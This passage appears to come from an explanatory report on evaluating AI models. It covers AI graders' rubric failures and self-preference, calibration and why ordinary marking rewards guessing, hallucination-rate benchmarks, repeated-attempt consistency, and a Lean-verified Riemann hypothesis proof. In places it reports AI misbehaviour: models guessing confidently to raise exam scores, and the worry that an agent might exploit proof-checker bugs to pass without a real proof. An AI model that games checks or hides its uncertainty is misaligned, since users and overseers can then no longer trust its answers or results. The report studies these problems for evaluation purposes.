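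The two versions often got the same score. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, so probably only a minority of the errors were harmless.

A rubric lists what its writers expected a good or bad answer to contain, so an unexpected error may not affect any of the criteria. The grader can then apply every criterion correctly and still give a dangerous answer full marks. Good prose therefore did not necessarily mislead the grader here.

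In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues used 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, with criteria written for each question. On the hardest pairs, the correct answer got the higher score about 77% of the time. When they removed the criteria that check specific facts, that share fell to about 47%, and ties rose from 4% to 39%. The remaining criteria, such as relevance and completeness, often could not separate a true answer from a false one.

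### Do models favour their own answers?

An AI grader may also grade its own responses more leniently, which is known as self-preference. Pombal and colleagues measured how often a grader wrongly passed its own responses on a criterion and divided this by how often it wrongly passed responses from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On a programming test, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. The cause may be repeated mistakes rather than a preference for its own style, since a model that misinterprets a problem when writing a program may misinterpret it the same way when grading the program and overlook the resulting error. On a test of following simple instructions, where a script could determine the correct verdict, ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two of the twelve models showed a statistically significant preference for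 their own responses.

Self-preference changed HealthBench scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 rated itself about four points higher than a panel of models did. The effect was larger on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. Five of the twelve models were, if anything, stricter with their own responses. In the Durham study, AI graders gave AI-written essays lower marks than student essays, while human markers gave the two groups nearly the same average.

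### Solutions and rubrics as remedies

Giving AI graders a correct solution helps them when a question has a definite answer. In the Durham study, all five graders, working without a solution, gave full marks to 13 answers to school and textbook questions that human markers gave zero. One of these answers put the force on the floor of a swimming pool at about 4.2 million newtons, which is the force of the water alone. The official answer, 28 million newtons, includes the air pressing down on the water. Yeadon and colleagues think the graders accepted such answers because they looked plausible, but in this case the graders may have read the question as asking only about the water.

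When the graders had the solution, the 13 cases fell to 2, but the number of correct answers that all five graders scored zero rose from 9 to 12. Having a solution can make a grader too strict about answers that are worded or rounded differently.

Splitting a rubric into separate decisions makes AI graders less reliable. Dev and colleagues compared five methods on four sets of expert-marked work. The simplest gives the grader the whole rubric and asks for one mark. Another has an AI rewrite the rubric. Two split the rubric, so that the grader either decides on each listed item separately or marks weighted sub-criteria. The last uses software to tune the prompt on artificial examples. The table shows GPT-4.1's average error as a share of the marking scale. The third column of figures combines the two splitting methods, since the researchers used only one of them on each set.

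| Work | Whole rubric | Rewritten rubric | Split rubric | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4% | 13.1% | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| Long answers in biology | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 46.9% |
| AI agents' attempts to order DNA | 3.8% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |

Grading with the whole rubric was best or nearly best on every set, though some smaller models did better with separate items. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 26% to 16%. The report's headline claim, that the simple method cuts error by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing newer or larger models with weaker ones that also used the whole rubric, not from comparing methods. The researchers did not test reasoning models or the effect of style.

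These results are compatible with the medical ones. A rubric works better if it lists the facts to check, but the grader does not have to check each fact separately. When Farrow and colleagues added criteria for known types of error, the graders caught more of those errors, but whoever writes the rubric would have to anticipate them. Checking answers against retrieved sources caught some errors that the rubrics missed. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers.

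### Instructions, length limits and panels

Telling a grader to ignore style did not prevent the essay penalties that Jadhav and colleagues measured. Asking it to reason step by step works better for some models. In Soumik's tests, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference for formatted answers from 0.68 to 0.49 and raised its success on pairs with a superficially appealing answer from 74% to 87%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on those pairs did not change. Showing each pair in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdicts differed lowered GPT-4o's success from 73% to 62%, because some correct choices became ties.

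When AI graders scored research ideas, a trained style detector helped them more than a simple instruction to consider style. The detector adds a label describing the text's style and an instruction not to reward it. Graders scored the good idea above the persuasive bad one 55% of the time with neither aid, 57% with the simple instruction, and 90% with the detector. The detector appears to have been trained on the same kinds of rewriting that the test used, so it may work less well on ordinary answers.

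None of these experiments measured the effect of a length limit. A limit would stop a model from gaining marks by padding its answer. This matters for human graders as well as AI graders such as Llama 3.3, because law professors also tended to choose longer answers. But a limit could also cut useful content, and formatting and tone could still affect the marks.

Using a panel of graders reduces the effect of faults that its members do not share. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models from different companies reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Averaging the psychology graders' marks did not correct their tendency to give middling marks, because all three models shared it.

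Disagreement within a panel can also help a person choose which marks to check. On the school and textbook questions in the Durham study, the 20% of answers on which the graders disagreed most accounted for 59% of the total error. On the essays, choosing scripts by disagreement was worse than choosing them at random.

A panel of AI graders may catch more errors when paired with a different kind of checker. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. A majority vote of AI graders caught 87% of the faults, and a program with fixed rules caught 71%. Together they caught 97%, without access to the correct answers. The test's original grader caught 91%, but it passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check.

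## Do models signal when they are likely to be wrong?

Models give some warning of their mistakes, but models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how much warning they give. Even when told to answer only if confident, the models that answer the most factual questions correctly give a wrong answer, rather than declining, on more than half of the questions they don't get right. One of Google's models almost never does this.

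Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. The first model's answers all sound confident, so a user has to check all 100 to find the mistakes. The second model marks its ten wrong answers and five of its right ones as uncertain, so the user has to check only 15. Both models get the same score on an ordinary exam. Whether a model signals doubt matters more when it writes well, because people who don't know a subject tend to trust a long, confident explanation whether or not it is right.

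### Stated confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. To measure this, testers group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. HLE's organisers combine the gaps into a root-mean-square calibration error:

error = √(*w*₁*g*₁² + *w*₂*g*₂² + …)

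Each *g* is the gap in one group, and each *w* is that group's share of all the answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence on 60 of them but gets 45 (75%) right, a gap of 15 points. It states 50% confidence on the other 40 and gets 20 right, so there is no gap. The calibration error is √(0.6 × 15² + 0.4 × 0²), or 11.6 points. This is higher than the average gap across all 100 questions, 9 points, because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

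The table shows the first HLE results and some later ones, from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5% | 73 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
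| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |

GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89 points, so its stated confidence must have averaged roughly 80% to 92%. GPT-5's could have averaged at most about 75%.

These figures make the models look worse than they would on ordinary questions, because of how HLE chose its questions. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence gets 900 right. If an exam keeps only the 100 it missed, the model's confidence on that exam is still 90% but its accuracy is zero, so its calibration error is 90 points. The four models with the highest errors in the table are the ones HLE used to screen questions in this way.

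Wrong answer keys also add to the error, as the corrections to HLE showed. But GPT-5 was not used in the screening, and wrong keys in about 15% of the questions could not account for all of its 50-point error. It was probably overconfident too.

All of these models are now old. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond and scores only correctness, so the newest results on these questions do not show whether calibration has improved.

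A model can be well calibrated without showing which of its answers are wrong. If a model scores 96% on GPQA Diamond and states 96% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero, but those confidence levels don't help a user find the seven or eight wrong answers. To be useful, a model's confidence must also be lower on its wrong answers than on its right ones.

### Why ordinary marking rewards guessing

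Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that exams lead models to answer without signalling uncertainty. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. The paper defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement. For example, when the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in the autumn.

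The first part of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into true and false ones. If a model cannot do the sorting, it will also write false statements, at a rate of at least about twice its sorting error:

rate of false statements ≳ 2 × rate of sorting errors

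Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fresh from pretraining should state falsehoods about such facts at a rate at least close to the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

This result applies only to models that faithfully reproduce the patterns of their training text. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list of facts, does arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers could therefore use the later stages of training to teach a model to admit ignorance. The second part of the argument explains why they have had limited success.

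Most exams give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits its doubts. This gives developers who want high scores a reason to prefer the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and HLE, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. Access to a search engine does not change the incentive, because guessing still loses no points when the search fails.

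They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering improves the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. The table shows the result for a model with a 60% chance of being right.

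| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score from answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary marking) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

On GPQA Diamond, a model that gets 191 questions right and seven wrong has the same ordinary score as one that gets 191 right and declines to answer the other seven. If each wrong answer lost nine points, the first model would score 128 and the second 191.

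Exams for people have used penalties for wrong answers, including India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering, because how cautious a model should be depends on the penalty. Testers could also repeat an exam at several thresholds. If a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, it should decline more questions as the threshold rises, and its remaining answers should be right more often. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and testing it does not require the model to state its confidence as a number.

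### How far does the argument go?

Kalai and colleagues show, by reasoning about incentives, that exams reward guessing. They did not compare a model trained under ordinary marking with one trained under penalties for wrong answers, so they do not show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from exams.

Other parts of training can also make a model overconfident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same point about exams, but it also attributes overconfidence to fine-tuning that exaggerates a model's apparent certainty and to training on human ratings that favour confident responses. If these causes have a large effect, changing how exams are marked would only partly solve the problem.

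A penalty can also prevent mistakes only when the model's confidence in its answer is low. A model with 95% confidence in a false answer will give it at any of the thresholds in the table. In the experiment on forbidding shortcuts, models were also poor at choosing which questions to decline.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" counts a wrong date the same as a dangerous error, and leaves out other ways of expressing doubt, such as giving a vaguer answer or asking the user a question. A long response may contain several errors, some more serious than others. The best penalty would depend on how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies by use.

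The strongest models now gain little from guessing on GPQA Diamond under ordinary marking, because they are unsure of few questions. But the leading models are often only a few questions apart, so even one lucky guess could change their ranking.

### Scoring wrong answers and admissions of ignorance separately

Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that takes account of whether a model declines to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. Models have no tools and are told to answer only if confident, because it is better to abstain than to be wrong. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, after dropping those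 that had become too easy and repairing faulty ones.

An AI grader compares each response with the answer key and marks it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A response that admits uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted.

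Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The three main scores are:

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, and it is easy to misread. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of the same total. Out of 100 questions, the model got 54 right and gave wrong answers to about 40 of the other 46.

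In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly, more than it answered correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest net score, 4.8, although its accuracy was 36%.

Models' knowledge has improved greatly since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, which must be about 57%. GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy and has a hallucination rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI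 has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The order is very different when the models are ranked by hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at about 4%. Its accuracy is below GPT-6.2 Astra's but at least 45%, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). Voss writes that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", which is the same misreading as before. The model got at least 45% of the questions right, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of them.

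Which model is better depends on the cost of a mistake. The net score deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads. With a penalty of nine points, it would score about 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, while Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 24. (The models might have declined more often if the instructions had announced the higher penalty.)

A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a program would also have a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the first results.

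Two models' rates are also not strictly comparable, because each rate covers only the questions that model missed. Claude Fable 5.2 missed about a fifth of the questions, presumably the hardest, while a weaker model also missed many easier ones.

These results support one of Kalai and colleagues' claims, that later training can greatly reduce guessing. The rate for Google's models fell from 88% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview to about 4% with Gemini 4 Carbon within a year, on two versions of the test that give similar scores. The results do not show that a change in marking caused the drop. They suggest that a general instruction to answer only when confident is not enough for every model, since GPT-6.2 Astra received one and still gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on most of the questions it did not get right. A test of the full proposal would have to specify a numerical confidence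 threshold and penalty for wrong answers.

Developers now have more reason to reduce guessing than they did in 2025. In the Artificial Analysis index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the score and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. Suppose a model has answered only the questions it knows, leaving a share *u* of all *N* questions unanswered. One more right answer adds 10/*N* points to its index score, and one more wrong answer subtracts 5/(*uN*) points. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 1/(1 + 2*u*). This threshold is 50% for a model that knows half the answers and 70% for one that knows 79%.

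The incentive already affects rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's 23-point gain over Google's previous large model partly to fewer hallucinations. Artificial Analysis also has a version of HLE's text-only multiple-choice questions that lets models decline to answer.

### Asking the same question again

When a model gives no sign of doubt, a user can ask the same question again. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. For example, a model gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, and each would have looked like a fact on its own.

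Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions, measures how often models keep answering correctly when they attempt the same question repeatedly. Kelly and colleagues used social-media posts about leading models' elementary mistakes to identify 23 basic skills, then wrote new prompts that each tested one skill. In one, the model sees a picture of a neon sign and must list the colour of the third letter of each word.

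A prompt had to be easy to explain and easy for people to solve, and a failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models (two Gemini models, two Claude models and GPT-5.5) also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The finished exam, released in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related prompts.

Kelly and colleagues report three kinds of score for 18 models. The single-attempt score is the usual share of right answers. The most generous score gives credit if a model can succeed within a family of variants when it has four attempts. The strictest gives credit only if the model succeeds on every repeated attempt at every variant in the family.

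The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and 100% on the generous score, but averaged 85.8% on the strictest score, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between the generous and strict scores ran from 7.6 points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. Even the best model failed about one in thirteen question families, and a single mistake is enough to fail a family. Rojas applies the one-in-thirteen figure to individual easy questions instead.

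The top models' mistakes are concentrated in a minority of families. These models got about 3% of single attempts wrong and failed about 14% of families on the strict score, so roughly one attempt in five was wrong within the families they failed. If the wrong attempts were spread over all four prompts in a family, asking the same question again would often reveal the problem. If a model always failed one prompt and always solved the other three, repeating the question would not reveal the problem, but rewording it would. Either pattern could produce these overall scores.

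The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because every family started from a prompt that at least one leading model had failed. The choice of screening models may also have affected the ranking. Four of the five came from Google and Anthropic, so the exam may reflect weaknesses typical of their models more than those of OpenAI's.

### From easy questions to expert ones

On any exam, a high score can hide inconsistency if the model attempts each question only once. If a model scores 96%, a single run can't show whether it would answer the same 96% of questions correctly every time or has a 96% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt. It would get 96% of the questions right four times in a row in the first case, but only about 85% in the second (0.96⁴).

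The amount of inconsistency that Kelly and colleagues found does not apply to expert exams. Most of the wrong answers involved images, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols. A model that miscounts coffee mugs may still reason reliably about quantum mechanics. Although reading a chemical diagram is a different task from reading a neon sign, the weakness matters more for expert exams that include images, such as HLE-Diamond, which has them in 272 of its 1,000 questions.

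Errors on easy questions are also easier to interpret. A model usually has the knowledge to answer an easy question, so an error is probably due to inconsistency. On an expert question, a mixture of right and wrong answers could also mean that the model does not know the answer and sometimes guesses correctly.

Direct evidence from expert questions is more encouraging. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics problems, on which models may run code. Artificial Analysis reports that, at its launch, seven leading models solved 30 of the problems on all five attempts. The answers are numbers, formulas or programs, so lucky guesses are very unlikely to explain such consistent success. Its index now uses only the other 40 problems. GPT-6 Astra led on those with 72% in October 2026, but by mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

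Consistency alone does not show that an answer is right, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The CritPt results are stronger evidence because a grading program also found the repeated answers correct. Artificial Analysis runs each HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience question only once, so the published scores do not show how many correct answers a model would repeat.

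## How far does exam accuracy extend beyond the exam?

A high exam score is good evidence that a model will answer similar questions correctly, but much weaker evidence that it can do an expert's work. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond but about 21% on a test of paid freelance projects. Models have also succeeded at tasks that exams don't include. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and a computer checked every step.

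### From correct answers to expert work

People who cite an exam score often conflate three claims: that the model answered the exam questions correctly, that it is accurate in the subject, and that it can do the work of an expert in the field.

If the answer key and marking are sound, a high exam score shows that a model answers those questions accurately, but it shows accuracy across the subject only if the questions also represent the subject. The 198 questions in GPQA Diamond are not a random sample of all questions in biology, physics and chemistry, because their writers wanted questions that were hard to look up and had one defensible answer. If they were a random sample, a score of 96.3% would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, and we could be fairly sure that the model would get more than 93% of all such questions right. As it is, the score applies to short, self-contained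 questions with settled answers, which are only part of a science.

Exam scores support a claim about expert work only if the work consists mostly of answering similar questions, or if someone has shown that models with higher scores also do the work better. An exam marked against an answer key doesn't test a chemist's ability to decide which reaction to study, notice that a sample is contaminated, or explain the result to people who have to act on it.

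HLE's organisers prohibited open-ended questions and questions that depend on subjective interpretation. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* states that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence".

### Estimating the ability behind a score

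Psychologists cannot observe a trait such as openness to experience, so they infer it from answers to many questions. Answers to questions about the same trait should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with answers to questions about something else (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, applies this reasoning to language models. If two mathematics tests rank models in much the same order, but a geography quiz does too, the mathematics tests may be measuring a general skill at taking tests.

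The usual statistical tool is a latent factor model. For one language model, it says

*x* = *Lf* + *u*

Here *x* is the list of the model's scores on all the tests, and *f* is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, or factors. *L* is a table of weights showing how much each test depends on each ability, and *u* is error specific to a test, caused by a confusing instruction, for example. A computer searches for the weights and abilities that best reproduce the scores of many models at once. In the version Kearns used, the researcher chooses only the number of abilities in advance, then works out what each might be from the tests with the largest weights for it.

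Language models raise a difficulty that people do not. Larger models do better at almost everything, so the computer may find one dominant "ability" that is mostly size. Kearns therefore makes each ability depend on *n*, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model):

ability = *w* × log(*n*) + individual difference

The last term allows two models of the same size to differ. The next step is to turn abilities into a score. On a multiple-choice test the score cannot rise above 100%, and even a hopeless model gets some questions right by guessing, so Kearns uses an S-shaped curve:

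score = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

*θ* is the weighted sum of the abilities that matter for the test, *b* is the test's difficulty, *a* is how steeply scores rise with ability, and *c* is the score from blind guessing. With five options, *c* is 0.2. When *θ* equals *b*, a model scores 0.2 + 0.8/2, or 60%. A far weaker model scores close to 20%, and a far stronger one close to 100%. The available software could not fit this curve directly, so Kearns applied the inverse of the curve to the scores and fitted straight lines to the result.

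Kearns used public leaderboard data on 4,395 open models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that involve counting objects, spotting sarcasm or tracking who has swapped what with whom. The leaderboard's software recorded whichever option a model gave the highest probability, so the models wrote nothing and fluency could not affect the scores.

The models' rankings on any two sets of puzzles had an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. The correlation was 0.93 between two sets that both involve looking up the attributes of listed objects, but only 0.11 between a set about sports and one about working out who is lying. How well a model's rank on one test predicts its rank on another can therefore depend heavily on how similar the tests are.

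In the ordinary latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared, and it rose with language model size. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that including size shows the single general ability to be an illusion. But the thesis also tested a version with the S-shaped curve and without size, which gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so most of the change came from the curve. The three factors in Kearns's model also still rose with size.

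Kearns then tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on puzzle sets left out of the analysis one at a time. For each set, Kearns fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores and tested it on the highest 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 using model size alone, 1.47 using a rival method that ignores error in individual tests, and 1.16 using Kearns's method. The improvement over the rival method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single set of puzzles about working out when a person could have done something.

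Both methods that used other test scores did much better than size alone. This gives some support to inferring a wider ability from one set of questions, but the support is limited because every set came from the same collection and had the same format. Many of the 4,395 models may also be near copies of each other. In an earlier study of the same leaderboard, Ilić and Gignac cut 3,862 models to 591, largely by removing redundant ones. Kearns acknowledges that the puzzles are contrived and bear little resemblance to real situations, so the analysis does not test whether the ability extends to expert work.

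### The sceptical case

Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that nobody has justified inferring a model's accuracy on other tasks from its exam scores. Developers tune their models to do well on famous tests, and the tests then lose much of their value as measures. Similarly, coaching people for an IQ test raises their scores but makes those scores worse at predicting performance on other tasks. Test designers also rarely check whether models that score well do good work in practice. Fodor cites interviews with 19 policy analysts, researchers and industry professionals who had used benchmarks to make decisions. Most of them doubted that the scores had much bearing on real tasks.

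An experiment with BERT, an early language model from Google, shows how a high score can mislead. Researchers trained BERT on logic problems, and it solved new problems almost perfectly if the same procedure had generated them. When a slightly different procedure generated problems of the same kind, accuracy dropped, falling close to chance on the harder ones. BERT had learned statistical quirks of the first procedure, and testing it on new problems would not have revealed this unless they were also generated differently. The later models that could define a concept but not use it were also less competent than their correct answers suggested.

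Fodor's argument about GPQA is less convincing. Human experts did four times as well as non-experts on the hardest subset and twice as well on easier questions, while models scored about the same on both. Fodor takes this as a sign that models rely on superficial methods. But the organisers selected that subset in a way that exaggerates the gap between experts and non-experts. The selection didn't use model scores, so there is no reason to expect them to show the same pattern.

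Fodor also objects that FrontierMath marks only final answers, which models can reach by shortcuts, and doubts that reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 do more than imitate the steps in their training data. That doubt was reasonable in February 2025, when outsiders had hardly tested these models, but later mathematical results have resolved it for the strongest systems. The complaint that nobody had shown how scores relate to real work applies however good the models are, and still has to be answered for each kind of work.

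### A proof that a computer checked

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps, definitions and axioms by fixed rules, so good writing does not help a proof pass. Human judges found that many olympiad proofs included steps that were said to "clearly" hold but were not justified. Lean rejects such a step unless the code supplies the missing argument.

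The danger is in what surrounds the kernel. The code might prove a different theorem from the one its title announces, or exploit a bug in the checker. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out within a day:

- They used a statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
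- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
- Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false one.

The two verified checkers were a recent precaution. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and there was a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the verified checkers, had not seen an agent try this without being asked to.

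Outside mathematicians also checked the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the library files matched the official ones byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the definitions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel accepted all of the about 1.5 million declarations they depend on.

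The proof is therefore correct, although hardly anyone can follow it. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge released no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still leaves thirteen of its main hypotheses unproved. On the day Alpöge announced the proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft of a rival proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres writes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Masullo had not finished the draft, so this example does not compare the abilities of people and machines. But people could read his draft and it still had mistakes, which shows that a proof's readability is separate from its correctness.

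No proof of the hypothesis existed before, so Claude can't have memorised one. Guessing the final answer would not be evidence of ability either, because the answer was always going to be "true". The result shows that a model can contribute to a very long and entirely valid argument, but not what the model would have done alone.

### How much the mathematician contributed

Alpöge describes combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and guiding the work to the right analogous case, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Borretti (2026), in *Re*). This took months. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, stresses that an exceptional mathematician steered the project, and believes that current AI could not have done it unaided. Alpöge's guidance is well documented, but it does not show that Claude needed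 it, so Marcus's claim about unaided AI is a guess.

Other results needed much less help. Torres summarises a report in *Quanta Magazine* that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, counts 706 significant results in the release. A person still had to choose the problems and write the prompts, but if one prompt was enough, the model did the reasoning itself.

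Whether this ability extends to other fields is uncertain. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expects the methods to work for anything that "you can definitely test". These views are compatible, because no program can check a wedding plan the way it can check a formal proof.

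### Why published successes give no error rate

To calculate an error rate, we need to know how many attempts failed. If OpenAI's model attempted 400 problems to get 377 results, it succeeded 94% of the time. If it attempted 40,000, it succeeded less than 1% of the time. The mathematics is equally correct in both cases, but we would expect the model to solve the next problem only in the first.

This gap is easy to overlook when a computer can check answers and discard the wrong ones. A system can produce thousands of wrong proofs, use the proof checker Lean to reject them, and publish the one that passes. Someone who asks the same model a question in a field without such a checker gets a single, unfiltered answer.

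Success on a problem chosen in advance is stronger evidence than success on whichever problems AI happened to solve. Yudkowsky makes this point about the Riemann hypothesis. Earlier results left open whether AI was solving famous problems that turned out to be easier for it, but people had named this one for decades as the sign to watch for, which removes the suspicion that it was chosen because it was easy. One problem still doesn't give a success rate, and others that people named in advance remain open. First Proof's ten problems are more useful for estimating one, since its organisers fixed the list beforehand and reported the failures.

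### Proteins that bind in the laboratory

OpenAI does report the failures in its protein experiments. On 24 November 2026, its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced laboratory tests of proteins designed to attach to a chosen target, which matters for many drugs. The tests measure whether a protein binds, regardless of how well a model describes it.

In the main experiment described in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026), researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and marked where a new protein should attach to each. GPT-6.2 wrote programs that designed the shape of a small protein to fit. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then supplied an amino acid sequence that should fold into that shape, and other specialised models chose the most promising candidates. The company Onava made 322 of them and found signs of binding in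 35, or 10.9%.

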